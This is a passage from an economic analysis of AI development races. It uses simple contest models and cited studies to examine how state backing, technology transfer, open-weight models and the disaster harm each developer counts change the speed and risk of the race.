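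The 80,000 closures are not enough to tell which of these readings is right. Beraja and colleagues counted about 1.4 million Chinese companies with AI-related registrations, so if the two counts are comparable, about 6% closed in two years, which is too few to call a collapse. The closures do show that the state lets many small AI companies fail. Wang also finds that state funds with nominal horizons of 15 to 20 years usually invest on much shorter ones, because national managers delegate the investing to regional bodies and private firms. A fund that needs quick results is unlikely to rescue the same company repeatedly, but it may also abandon research that needs more time.

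None of this shows what would happen to a leading laboratory, because a government can let thousands of start-ups close and still rescue its best developer. Developers outside China may expect such a rescue too. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* raises the possibility that public shareholdings would make US AI companies "too big to fail", and recalls the controversy when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could help pay for computing infrastructure. A private developer that counted on such help would have a soft budget constraint too, even if its only goal were profit.

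## Adding technology transfer as a goal and as a leak

A developer can get help from its rival as well as from its government. Technology transfer is the movement of know-how from the developer that created it to another, by agreement, purchase, imitation or theft. In a race model, it can speed up the recipient, but it can also give the follower a reason to wait or shrink the prize that the leader is racing for. One leak may have all of these effects, so a modeller has to estimate the size of each.

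### Waiting, copying and losing customers

Suppose that developer 2's government wants its country to have the technology and doesn't much care who invents it. If developer 1 wins, developer 2 can buy or copy enough to get 60% of what winning would have brought. Its runner-up value, β, is 0.6, so winning is worth only 40 more than losing:

w2 = V(1 − β)/c = 100 × 0.4/1 = 40.

Developer 2 now puts in 8.2 units of effort instead of 25 and mostly waits for developer 1. Total effort falls to 28.6 and the risk of disaster to 5.7%. Developer 1 also gains. It wins 71% of the time because its rival puts in less effort, and its expected profit doubles to 51.

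Copying may also take customers from the winner. If developer 1 loses 30% of its prize this way, its stake falls to 70. Finally, know-how that leaks during the race can make developer 2's research cheaper. If it halves developer 2's cost, it has the same effect as a government paying half the bills.

| What the transfer does | Developer 1's effort | Developer 2's effort | Total effort | Risk of disaster |
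|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 | 50 | 10% |
| Gives developer 2 a runner-up value of 0.6 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 28.6 | 5.7% |
| Takes 30% of developer 1's prize | 17.0 | 24.2 | 41.2 | 8.2% |
| Halves developer 2's cost | 22.2 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 13.3% |
| Runner-up value and smaller prize | 16.2 | 9.3 | 25.5 | 5.1% |
| All three | 17.4 | 19.9 | 37.3 | 7.5% |

With all three effects, developer 2 becomes a slight favourite, but the race is still slower than it would be without any transfer. If the leak doesn't reduce the leader's prize, it slows the race whenever the share of the prize the follower gets by losing exceeds the share of its costs the leak removes. At a runner-up value of 0.6, copying would have to save developer 2 more than 60% of its costs before total effort rose above 50. If the leader also loses 30% of its prize, that threshold rises to about 77%.

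A modeler can easily count the same help twice, once in c and once in β. Copying lowers c only if it makes winning cheaper. If a developer can cheaply reproduce last year's best model but is no better placed to build next year's, copying has only made second place better for it, and that benefit should be counted in β.

The runner-up value also depends on what the government wants. Suppose it values a win by developer 2 at 200, the commercial prize plus another 100. If the extra 100 comes from having the technology, a copy delivers 60% of it, just as it does of the commercial prize. Developer 2's stake is then 80 and, with developer 1's prize intact, the risk is 8.9%. If it comes from being first, a copy delivers none of it, so the stake is 140 and the risk 11.7%. A government that wants adoption, as many Chinese plans suggest Beijing does, is closer to the first case.

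### Why a leader may run faster when rivals are close

The running example has one prize and one finish, so a leak can only shrink the leader's prize. But AI companies sell one model after another, and much of what the leader earns depends on being ahead at the time, so it may respond to faster copying by releasing new models more often.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader earns an extra 10 a month for as long as nobody can match its latest model, and that each new model costs 30 to develop. If rivals need twelve months to catch up, one model a year keeps the leader ahead all year and brings a profit of 90. If they need four months, the leader does best with three models a year, which bring a profit of 30, compared with 20 from two models and 10 from one. If rivals need just two months, each model earns 20 and costs 30, so the leader stops developing new models.

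Faster copying therefore triples the leader's research at first and later ends it. A modeller who uses the one-shot formula for such a leader could get both the size and the direction of the effect wrong. To settle the question, the modeller needs to estimate how long a lead lasts and how much income the leader loses when it ends.

### Public developers when imitation is easy

In Delbono and Denicolò's patent race model, a public firm spends less on research than the private firm it replaces. This result assumes that nobody can imitate the winner. Poyago-Theotoky (1998) dropped that assumption in *Research-and-Development Competition in a Mixed Duopoly Under Uncertainty and Easy Imitation*. When imitation is easy, private firms tend to invest too little, since each would rather copy research than pay for it. A public firm has no such motive to wait for others to innovate, because it counts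 the benefit to everybody.

She found that the public firm invests more than the private one, and more than is best for society. The private firm invests less than is best for society, and less than it would if its competitor were also private. Gil Moltó, Poyago-Theotoky and Zikos write in *Public Policy towards R&D in a Mixed Duopoly with Spillovers* that dropping the assumption of perfect patents can reverse almost all of Delbono and Denicolò's results.

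A small example with invented numbers, simpler than her model, reproduces the pattern. If either firm succeeds, both can use the innovation at once. Each firm earns 20 from it and consumers gain another 20. A firm has to spend 50x² to succeed with probability x.

| | First private firm's chance | Second firm's chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two private firms | 17% | 17% | 31% |
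| One private, one public | 9% | 55% | 59% |
| Best joint plan | 37.5% | 37.5% | 61% |

The public firm nearly doubles the chance of an innovation, but two firms each making a moderate effort would achieve a slightly higher chance for less money, because costs rise steeply with effort. Society still gains from having the public firm in this example. In Poyago-Theotoky's model, society can gain or lose, and with quadratic research costs the result depends on the size of the innovation.

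A foreign rival weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If the state ignores the 20 that a foreign private firm earns, its public firm aims for a 35% chance of success instead of 55%, while the private firm aims for 13%.

*Public regulation of R&D racings* (Bontems and Vercammen, 2006), a preliminary draft about agricultural biotechnology, shows how a single model can produce both results. The race still has one winner, but an invention also makes later inventions possible, and the inventor cannot collect their value. Research costs are set so that two private firms would each succeed with probability 40%. If one firm is public instead, and society gains no more than the inventor earns, the public firm chooses a probability of 29% and its private rival 43%. If society gains 50% more than the inventor earns, the public firm chooses 46% and the private firm 38%. The two choose the same probability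 when society's gain exceeds the inventor's profit by a third. So before predicting that a public laboratory will restrain a race, a modeller has to ask how much of an invention's value the inventor cannot collect.

Leakage during research can change how rivals react to each other. In the model of Gil Moltó and colleagues, a public firm and a private firm do research to cut their production costs, and a fraction of each firm's cost reduction passes to the other for free. Each firm's research therefore hurts its competitor by making the firm stronger in the market, but also helps by lowering the competitor's costs. If less than 17% leaks, each firm does less research when the other does more. Above 17%, the public firm responds by doing more, and above 33%, the private firm does too. Spencer and Brander's case for subsidies requires a rival that cuts back in response, so heavy leakage would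 probably weaken it. However, these thresholds come from one set of cost and demand formulas, and the model includes no prize for being first.

Leakage also bears on whether public or private firms innovate more. In her survey, Poyago-Theotoky compares Nett's result, in which the private firm invests more, with a 2015 paper by Zhang and Zhong. They add spillovers, meaning know-how that reaches others without payment, and find that the public firm innovates more when spillovers are strong.

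### If every laboratory published at once

Complete openness is the limiting case of the reasoning about runner-up values. If each of the three frontier labs in Gan's model published its capability findings immediately, all three would work from one shared frontier. A lab that did more research would bring forward every lab's arrival equally, so it wouldn't improve its own odds of winning the commercial prize.

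Sharing a frontier also removes the uncounted hazard, the two thirds of its own danger that each lab ignores. One lab's extra research then moves the common arrival date and raises the common hazard, each by a third as much as the same increase at all three labs would. The lab therefore weighs benefit and hazard in the same proportion as the whole industry would. In Gan's calibration, average research falls to the same level as under a common rule.

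Gan gives three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. First, a lab that publishes late has a head start until it does. In his calibration, a six-month lag would multiply the lab's odds against a rival by nearly 1.6. Second, labs keep some research private, which gives them back a reason to hurry. Third, foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish, which the model leaves out.

The result also doesn't explain why a lab would publish at all. A lab that secretly withheld one finding while the others published theirs would gain an advantage, so someone would have to enforce openness. Gan adds that limiting publication to domestic labs would require a way to keep foreigners out.

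The foreign channel is the most serious omission for a mixed race. In the running example, complete publication gives both developers a runner-up value of 1, which ends a purely commercial contest. But if each developer's government adds a bonus of 100 for being first, publication lets the loser earn the commercial prize but not the bonus. Both stakes then stay at 100 and the risk at 10%. That is half the 20% that the same two governments would produce without publication, so openness helps, but it does not slow the labs to the pace they would keep under a common rule.

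### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

A leader can also share know-how deliberately, in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this as a bargain between two states, one of which is ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. A discovery that only the leader has is worth twice as much to it as one that both have. Any new discovery may turn out to be the breakthrough that ends the race, but neither state knows in advance which one will. The breakthrough benefits the winner and harms the loser from then on.

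Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the distance between them stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both race from then on. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology but gives up its chance at the breakthrough, which the leader is sure to reach first. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

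Whether they can agree depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one numerical case, both accept the bargain when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, the laggard would rather race, since it has a fair chance of winning. If it is three behind, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries, because the laggard is no longer much of a threat.

This middle range appears when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would do research however far behind it was, but not so valuable that an agreement is impossible at any distance. If discoveries are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out with or without an agreement.

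Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 in the same numerical case, the leader refused to share at any distance, because sharing had protected it against a loss that was now small.

The leader could offer money instead, but a laggard that received it all at once could take it and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments instead, it moves further ahead while the laggard stands still, until the laggard can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep honouring the agreement. For some parameter values, however, only money works.

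The bargain can work without perfect monitoring. If the laggard can do research secretly, the bargain can still hold when the breakthrough is probably far off, or when accidents are likely or would be severe. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree on a fixed schedule of transfers. Bad luck may break that schedule, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has discovered nothing for a while from one that is withholding discoveries.

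Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, including several that could have built their own within years, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries can now make nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

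Other explanations for this restraint include security guarantees from allies. The historian Swango disputes that the United States saw the treaty as an exchange at all. Some studies have also found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons later, though one of them found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Unlike in the model, the decisive technology already existed, so the leaders had nothing left to win.

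The players in this model are states, and a state can offer the bargain only if it controls what its developers do. The US government would have to get discoveries from private companies, and the Chinese government would have to stop DeepSeek and Alibaba from doing the research they say they want to do. The bargain also suits a laggard that wants to be first much less than it suits one that wants to have the technology. The paper is a preliminary draft that relies partly on numerical results, so its middle range is better read as a possibility than as a measured quantity.

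If know-how leaks without any bargain, the effect on safety depends on how hostile the states are and how capable the laggard is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also a preliminary draft, models two states that choose between deploying a risky technology now and waiting until they understand it better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard does not deploy the risky technology unless it catches up, so a leak that lets it catch up raises the danger to both. If hostility is high and the laggard is capable, the laggard already deploys early because it has no other way to win, and catching up lowers the shared danger.

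Sharing safety knowledge can also backfire, because a state may respond to a safer technology by deploying a more powerful version of it. Stafford and colleagues find that beyond some level of safety, further improvements always lower the total risk, and that hostile states reach this level sooner than friendlier ones. Hostile states were already willing to deploy the powerful version, so better safety changes their choices less.

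### Technology in exchange for a market

Governments have long used access to their markets to obtain technology. In *Quid Pro Quo*, Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) studied China's use of this policy with a model of the world economy. Companies in the model build up know-how that they can use in several countries at once, and China admits foreign companies only if they hand over some of it. Holmes and colleagues used Chinese patents to work out the likely terms of these deals and data on foreign investment to estimate the model, and concluded that the policy significantly affected innovation and welfare around the world.

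A company may accept such terms even though it will lose customers to copying. If developer 1 gives developer 2 a runner-up value of 0.6 and thereby loses 30 of its own prize, but gains access to a market worth 30 to it if it wins, its stake is back at 100. Total effort is then 28.6, and developer 1 expects twice the profit it would make in a race without transfer. A company with several competitors has another reason to accept, because one of them may take the market if it refuses.

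The car industry provides evidence of how much know-how joint ventures transfer. For decades China required foreign carmakers to produce there through joint ventures with Chinese firms. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick, Cao and Li, 2020) compared detailed quality ratings for the joint ventures' cars and for purely Chinese models. Chinese carmakers tended to be strong in the same respects as the joint ventures to which they had ownership ties, which suggests that they learned from those ventures. Much of the know-how spread through workers who changed jobs and suppliers that served both sides. But Chinese firms also learned from nearby joint ventures to which they had no ownership ties, and the ties accounted for only a small part of the improvement in their cars. China would probably have obtained much of the benefit by letting foreign carmakers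 in without requiring joint ventures.

Howell (2018), in *Joint Ventures and Technology Adoption*, is more critical of joint ventures. After China tightened its fuel economy standards in 2009, Chinese carmakers met them largely by making smaller, less powerful and cheaper cars. Those with foreign joint ventures downgraded their own models more than those without. One explanation is that a firm with a share in a successful joint venture has less to gain from improving its own cars, which might compete with the venture's. A runner-up value works the same way in the running example, where developer 2 makes less effort because it does well even in second place.

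These findings suggest two corrections to a model in which market access leads directly to a transfer of know-how. The runner-up value that a government negotiates is likely to be larger than what its developer learns, and income from a partnership can weaken the developer's own research. However, technology can transfer much faster in AI than in the car industry. A carmaker learns from machinery, suppliers and years on a production line, whereas a developer with access to a model's weights can copy them in hours. Beijing has also had no market access to exchange for OpenAI's and Anthropic's technology, because neither company has offered its models in mainland China.

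### Model outputs, Manus and open weights

The best-known disputes about technology transfer in AI concern distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, and it repeated the charge to a US congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

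DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025. It wrote that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained some. Critics have also pointed out that the US companies trained their own models on other people's work without asking.

The accusations come from competitors that hold most of the evidence, and Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls. Even if all the accusations are true, they do not show that the Chinese government directed anything, since a company that cared only about profit would also want to save money. The accusations are also hard to translate into the race model. Outputs come from models a rival has already released, so they help a follower match what exists, which raises β. They would also lower c if the savings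 freed compute and researchers for new work. The leader's prize shrinks only to the extent that customers switch to the cheaper model. The number of exchanges is not enough to estimate any of these quantities.

A government may also want to keep know-how from leaving the country. Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry announced a review of the sale the next month, and the two companies separated after Chinese authorities intervened. Peng reports that by October 2026 Manus had raised more than $500 million in its first funding round since the split and was reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily.

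Such an intervention affects both sides of a race. Suppose developer 1 lost but could still obtain 30% of the prize by buying what the winner made. Its stake would be 70 and the risk of disaster 8.2%. If the winner's government blocks the sale, the stake returns to 100 and the risk to 10%. But founders who cannot sell to the highest bidder expect a smaller prize, so they have less reason to start a company or to hurry. Manus's new funding suggests that investors were not put off in this case, though one successful company is weak evidence about how many others were never founded.

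Chinese authorities were blocking the sale of Manus to Meta while Chinese developers were giving away the weights of some of their best models. The two policies are easier to reconcile because the sale of a company can transfer training data, knowledge of failed experiments and the people who will build the next model, none of which come with published weights.

*Disclosure of R&D knowledge in a mixed duopoly* (2020) presents a model in which a public firm gives away all its research knowledge and a private firm gives away none, even if it is foreign. Alibaba's open releases do not fit this pattern, but the model leaves out commercial reasons for openness, such as Alibaba's cloud business.

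Chinese open-weight models transfer technology to the rest of the world, including US developers, and can either intensify or weaken a race. Suppose that these free models lower the commercial prize from 100 to 70 for both developers in the running example. Total effort falls to 35 and the risk to 7%. If the models also cut each developer's research costs by 30%, both stakes return to 100 and the risk to 10%. If they instead leave costs unchanged but allow a third developer to enter, total effort is 46.7 and the risk is 9.3%.

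Free models help the leader less the further they lag behind it, because a frontier company learns little from a model weaker than its own. Followers and newcomers should get most of the savings, while the leader loses customers. Open models also attract open competitors. According to Peng, the US start-up Reflection released an open model in October 2026, positioned as a rival to the Chinese ones.

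## Adding disaster risk: whose harm each developer counts

So far, neither developer in the running example slows down for fear of a disaster. A real company might, and a government would also have to consider its population, so state backing might make a race safer. But a government may also protect its developer from the consequences of an accident, or want to win so much that it accepts more danger than a company would. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

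### Putting harm into the example

Let D be the loss that a developer counts if a disaster happens, in the same units as the prize. Because each unit of effort adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk, a developer that spends one more unit expects 0.002 × D more harm, and it treats this as a cost on top of its bills for chips and staff. Its effective stake becomes

w = V/(c + 0.002 × D).

The formulas for effort stay the same. Suppose developer 1 is still a private company that ignores the harm, but developer 2's government counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000, ten times the commercial prize. Developer 2's cost per unit of effort then rises from 1 to 3, and its stake falls from 100 to 33.3.

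| Developer 2 | Its effective stake | Developer 1's effort | Developer 2's effort | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, counts no harm | 100 | 25 | 25 | 10% |
| Ordinary prize, counts 1,000 | 33.3 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 5% |
| Values winning at 200, counts 1,000 | 66.7 | 24 | 16 | 8% |
| The same, with half its costs paid | 80 | 24.7 | 19.8 | 8.9% |
| Values winning at 200, half its costs paid, counts no harm | 400 | 16 | 64 | 16% |

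With the ordinary prize, counting the harm cuts total effort from 50 to 25, and the company that ignores the harm then wins three times out of four.

A subsidy has less effect on a developer that counts harm. Paying half of developer 2's costs now raises its stake only from 66.7 to 80, instead of doubling it, because the subsidy halves what the developer spends on chips and staff but doesn't reduce the expected harm.

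The example probably exaggerates how much one cautious developer can slow a race. As D grows, total effort falls toward zero, because the prize is the same however late developer 1 wins it, so developer 1 has no reason to hurry once its rival has almost withdrawn. A real company would still want revenue soon. If developer 1 kept spending 25 whatever its rival did, developer 2 would spend 3.9 and the risk would be 5.8% instead of 5%.

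### When state backing raises the risk

Total effort, w1w2/(w1 + w2), rises whenever either stake rises. So replacing a private developer with a state-backed one makes the race riskier if the state-backed developer has a higher effective stake, and safer if it has a lower one. The effective stake takes into account a developer's goals, its subsidies and the harm it counts.

The result depends as much on the private firm as on the state. The baseline firm counts no harm, but if private firms counted 250, two of them would each have a stake of 66.7 and the risk would be 6.7%. The table gives the harm a state-backed developer would have to count for the race to be exactly as risky as it was with the private firm.

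| State-backed developer | If private firms count no harm | If private firms count 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prize and costs | 0 | 250 |
| Government pays half its costs | 250 | 500 |
| Values winning at 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Both | 750 | 1,250 |

A government that values winning at 200 and counts 1,000 in harm from a disaster therefore makes the race safer if private firms are careless, but doesn't change the risk if they count 250. If it also pays half the costs, it raises the risk from 6.7% to 7.3%.

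A government may care only about its own citizens, so it is easy to overestimate how much harm a state counts. If a disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm at home and 1,000 abroad, a government that counted both would bring the risk in the example down to 3.3%, while one that counted only the harm at home would leave it at 5%. Similarly, the government in Abu Dhabi would count much less of the harm from a global disaster than the one in Beijing, because it has far fewer citizens. The people who direct the developer may also count less of the harm than their government does, especially if they expect to keep their jobs after an accident.

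A state may place a higher value on winning just when the danger is greatest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the formula, V and D would both be high, and their ratio determines the speed, so an official who fears a disaster may still approve a faster programme than a company would.

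Shielding a developer from liability has the opposite effect from concern for citizens. Suppose that private firms count 250 in harm only because of fines and lawsuits, and that a government exempts its own developer from both and counts no harm itself. The developer's stake rises from 66.7 to 100, and the risk rises from 6.7% to 8%.

The comparison of stakes measures only speed, so it treats each unit of effort as equally dangerous, whichever developer makes it. If developer 2 had the same stake as a private firm in the baseline, but worse safety practices made each unit of its effort 50% more dangerous, the risk would rise from 10% to 12.5% with no change in speed. A modeller therefore needs evidence about developers' safety practices as well as their goals.

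### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In the running example, a developer can reduce the danger only by slowing down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Resources spent on speed improve its chance of reaching AGI first, while those spent on safety delay arrival but lower the probability of "doom" once somebody reaches AGI.

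In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts more of its share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom. Each firm expects to gain from AGI if the number of firms is below a critical number, but above it firms keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it raises the risk of doom on one side of the critical number and lowers it on the other.

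A small example with invented numbers, simpler than their model, shows how such results can arise. Each firm's chance of reaching AGI at any moment is proportional to what it spends on speed. When a firm reaches AGI, the probability of disaster equals the share of its resources that it spent on speed, so a firm that spent 20% on speed has a 20% chance of causing one. Safe success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, every firm loses 100 in a disaster, and firms discount the future by 10% a year. A firm working alone and spending everything on speed would take five years on average to reach AGI if it had few resources, and six months if it had ten times as many.

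| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, few resources | Share spent on speed, ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.2% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 28.1% | 29.2% |

The critical size here is three firms. Before knowing who will win, each of two firms with ample resources expects to gain about 19 when AGI arrives. With six firms, each expects to lose about 17. All six would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none gains by stopping alone. A firm expects a payoff of about 42 if it reaches AGI first, because it gets the prize if all goes well, and a loss of 29 if a rival does. Dziuda likewise argues in an article by University of Chicago Harris (2026), the university's school of public policy, that a disaster would also affect firms that had left the race, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

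Time preference explains why extra resources have opposite effects. Two firms want AGI soon, so they spend more on speed than they otherwise would. Ample resources shorten the wait anyway, which lets the firms shift some spending to safety. Six firms expect AGI to hurt them and would like to postpone it. When resources are ample, AGI is close whatever one firm does, so a firm that cuts its spending on speed delays AGI only a little. Each firm therefore spends more on speed.

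Jensen and colleagues found that the effect of cheaper compute on safety depends on how much harder it is to make more capable systems safe. In this model, the effect of a subsidy also depends on how many developers are competing. A government that gives more resources to each of two laboratories might make them safer, but the same grants to each of six laboratories might make them more dangerous.

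### When a cautious public laboratory helps

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that, in some environments, a cautious public developer can improve welfare by entering the race. According to University of Chicago Harris, a government project that put safety before speed could offer a safer way to reach AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

To see when this would happen, suppose in the small example that a public laboratory has the same ample resources as each private firm but commits to spending only 10% of them on speed.

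| Developers | Share private firms spend on speed | Probability of disaster when AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Two private firms | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| One private firm and the public laboratory | 17.0% | 14.4% |
| Two private firms and the public laboratory | 22.3% | 20.1% |
| Six private firms | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Six private firms and the public laboratory | 29.1% | 28.1% |

The laboratory does the most good when it replaces a private firm, because the remaining firm then faces a slower rival and moves resources to safety. If the laboratory joins two private firms instead, they spend slightly more on speed because they have one more competitor for a prize worth winning. The probability of disaster still falls a little, because the laboratory sometimes wins, but the industry's combined speed rises by almost a third. Society then has less time to prepare, and the probabilities in the table don't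 include that loss.

In the crowded industry, private firms become slightly more careful when the public laboratory joins. They would expect to lose 10 if it won, compared with 17 otherwise, so they have less reason to try to beat it. In this example, private firms become more careful when they would rather see the laboratory win than let the race continue without it. That is more likely when there are many firms and the laboratory is clearly safer.

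The laboratory also has to remain cautious. If it spent 40% on speed instead of 10%, its entry alongside two private firms would raise the probability of disaster from 20.8% to 32.9%. A promise of caution, like an order to race, affects rivals only if they expect it to last, and a government could easily change its mind after seeing a foreign rival pull ahead. University of Chicago Harris stresses that private firms' promises to go slowly also restrain competitors only if they are convincing.

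### Who releases a dangerous system first

Counted harm slows a developer only if slowing down reduces the harm. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a situation in which it may not. Two developers are both close to releasing AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. Releasing it costs I. It works safely with probability π and is then worth V to the winner. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each developer D, whoever released it. The two payoffs are

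- for the developer that releases first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the developer that waits, −(1 − π)D.

The expected harm from the disaster is the same in both, so it doesn't affect which one a developer prefers. Releasing first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

For example, let π be 90%, I be 9 and D be 450. A developer gains by going first once AGI is worth more than 10. A developer with no rival would release it only if it were worth more than 60, because it would also count the 45 of expected harm. A planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until it was worth 110. If AGI is worth 50, the developer that goes first expects to lose 9, while the one that waits expects to lose 45. Tan calls the range between 10 and 60 the "suicide region", in which developers release a system even though each expects to be worse off as a result. Raising D widens this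 range by raising the upper limit and leaving the lower one at 10.

Tan assumes that D is the same for both developers and leaves unequal harm to future work. His equations imply that the result would still hold if D differed, because each developer compares two outcomes for itself and both include its own D. A government that counted a harm of 45,000 and a company that counted 450 would both gain by going first once AGI was worth more than 10.

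This differs from the running example, where a developer that counts more harm spends less, because restraint has a different effect in each model. In the running example, total dangerous effort falls when developer 2 makes less effort, whereas in Tan's model, if developer 2 waits, developer 1 releases an equally dangerous system. If both models are right about their own stage, concern for a large population would slow development more than it would delay the final decision to release.

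Tan's result changes when the systems are not equally safe. If a developer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, it also expects going first to reduce the probability of disaster. Tan calls this benefit, which equals D times the difference in safety, the "saviour premium". Suppose a government that counts 450 in harm from a disaster gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and a rival's system 80%. The premium is 45, which exceeds the cost of 9, so the government would release its system first even if AGI earned nothing. If the two probabilities were reversed, it would wait until AGI was worth 67.5.

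So counting more harm makes a developer speed up if it trusts itself more than its rival, and slow down if it trusts its rival more. Tan cites the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have all justified competing by arguing that they would develop AI more responsibly than others. A government with a low opinion of a foreign government could easily reason the same way. Tan doubts that a survivable accident would calm a race by itself. It would raise every developer's estimate of D, which has no effect on their pace if they consider themselves equally safe and speeds them up if each considers itself safer.

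Liability that falls only on the developer releasing the system has a different effect from harm that everybody shares. If that developer expects to pay a penalty of 450 should its system prove unsafe, a company gains by going first only when AGI is worth more than 60. A state-backed developer whose government would waive the penalty gains when AGI is worth 10 or more. In this model, exemption from liability matters more than the size of the population whose harm the government counts.

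The conclusion depends on the rival being ready to release its own system at once. Tan compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to release for later research. But π in his model rises with every month of safety work, so both developers would face less danger if both waited. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the earlier choice of whether to accelerate at all. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint can last if the harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of being first. The size of the harm matters in their model because each side's restraint depends on the other's.

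Waiting can also be worthwhile if a failure is survivable. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead companies to deploy AI too early, but that companies may also delay to learn from a rival's experiment. Deploying too early becomes more likely as the companies' technologies become more similar. In Tan's model, a developer can't learn anything useful by waiting for a rival's disaster, because the disaster ruins both of them.

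### Safety records under public and private ownership

The people who run a government's developer respond to the losses that affect them, even though the government may say that it counts the whole population's losses. Older industries offer some evidence on whether ownership changes which losses managers respond to.

American nuclear power is a useful case because its disasters are rare and its safety records are detailed. Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at these reactors with changes at reactors that stayed with their utilities, and found that safety improved at the transferred reactors.

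In the earlier version in Hausman (2013), *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, unplanned changes in a reactor's power fell by 17% after a transfer, fires by 46%, and the more serious enforcement actions by federal regulators by 35%. Workers' average radiation exposure fell by 18%. The estimates for unsafe events are imprecise, but they rule out moderate increases. The reactors also generated more electricity, which gave them more opportunity for accidents. Per unit of electricity, the improvement was larger, and it was statistically clearer for power changes and enforcement actions.

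Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe event often shuts a reactor down. Electricity sells for much more than it costs to produce in a running reactor, so a company in a competitive market loses a lot of profit during a shutdown. A regulated utility could sometimes pass part of that loss on to its customers, which is close to having a soft budget constraint.

The comparison provides little direct evidence about state ownership, since most of the sellers were investor-owned utilities. It supports the narrower point that operators take more care when they bear the cost of common failures. It also can't show whether the risk of a meltdown fell, because meltdowns are too rare to measure. An AI fault that takes a service offline resembles a reactor shutdown, and a company will want to prevent it for commercial reasons. The company has no comparable reason to address a dangerous capability that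 leaves the service running or a flaw that customers never notice.

Konisky and Teodoro (2016) argue in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that a public agency finds safety rules harder to obey than a private firm does, because its managers need political approval to raise prices or spend more. They argue that it also has less to lose by breaking the rules, because it has no shareholders to abandon it, seldom faces closure, and can ask political allies for relief. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, could hardly put the Navy out of business. And when the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, it eventually got an exemption from Congress.

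To test the argument, they used US records for more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act, and more than 4,200 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). A summary on an LSE blog gives these differences between public bodies and comparable private ones:

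| | Power plants and hospitals | Water utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Violations by public bodies | 20% more likely to commit a high-priority violation | 14% more health violations, 29% more likely to commit a monitoring violation |
| Penalties for public violators | 20% less likely to receive a fine, 1% less likely to receive any punitive sanction | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

The gap in violations is larger than most of the gaps in punishment. If fines were the only reason private firms counted 250 in the running example, a developer with a 20% lower chance of a fine would count 200, and the risk would rise only from 6.7% to 6.9%. So lenient enforcement alone is unlikely to explain the difference in violations. Konisky and Teodoro's other reasons, such as the political difficulty of paying for safety, may matter more. Wallsten and Kosec (2008) concluded in an earlier study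 of water systems that public and private operators differed little, but Konisky and Teodoro read that study's detailed results as broadly consistent with their own.

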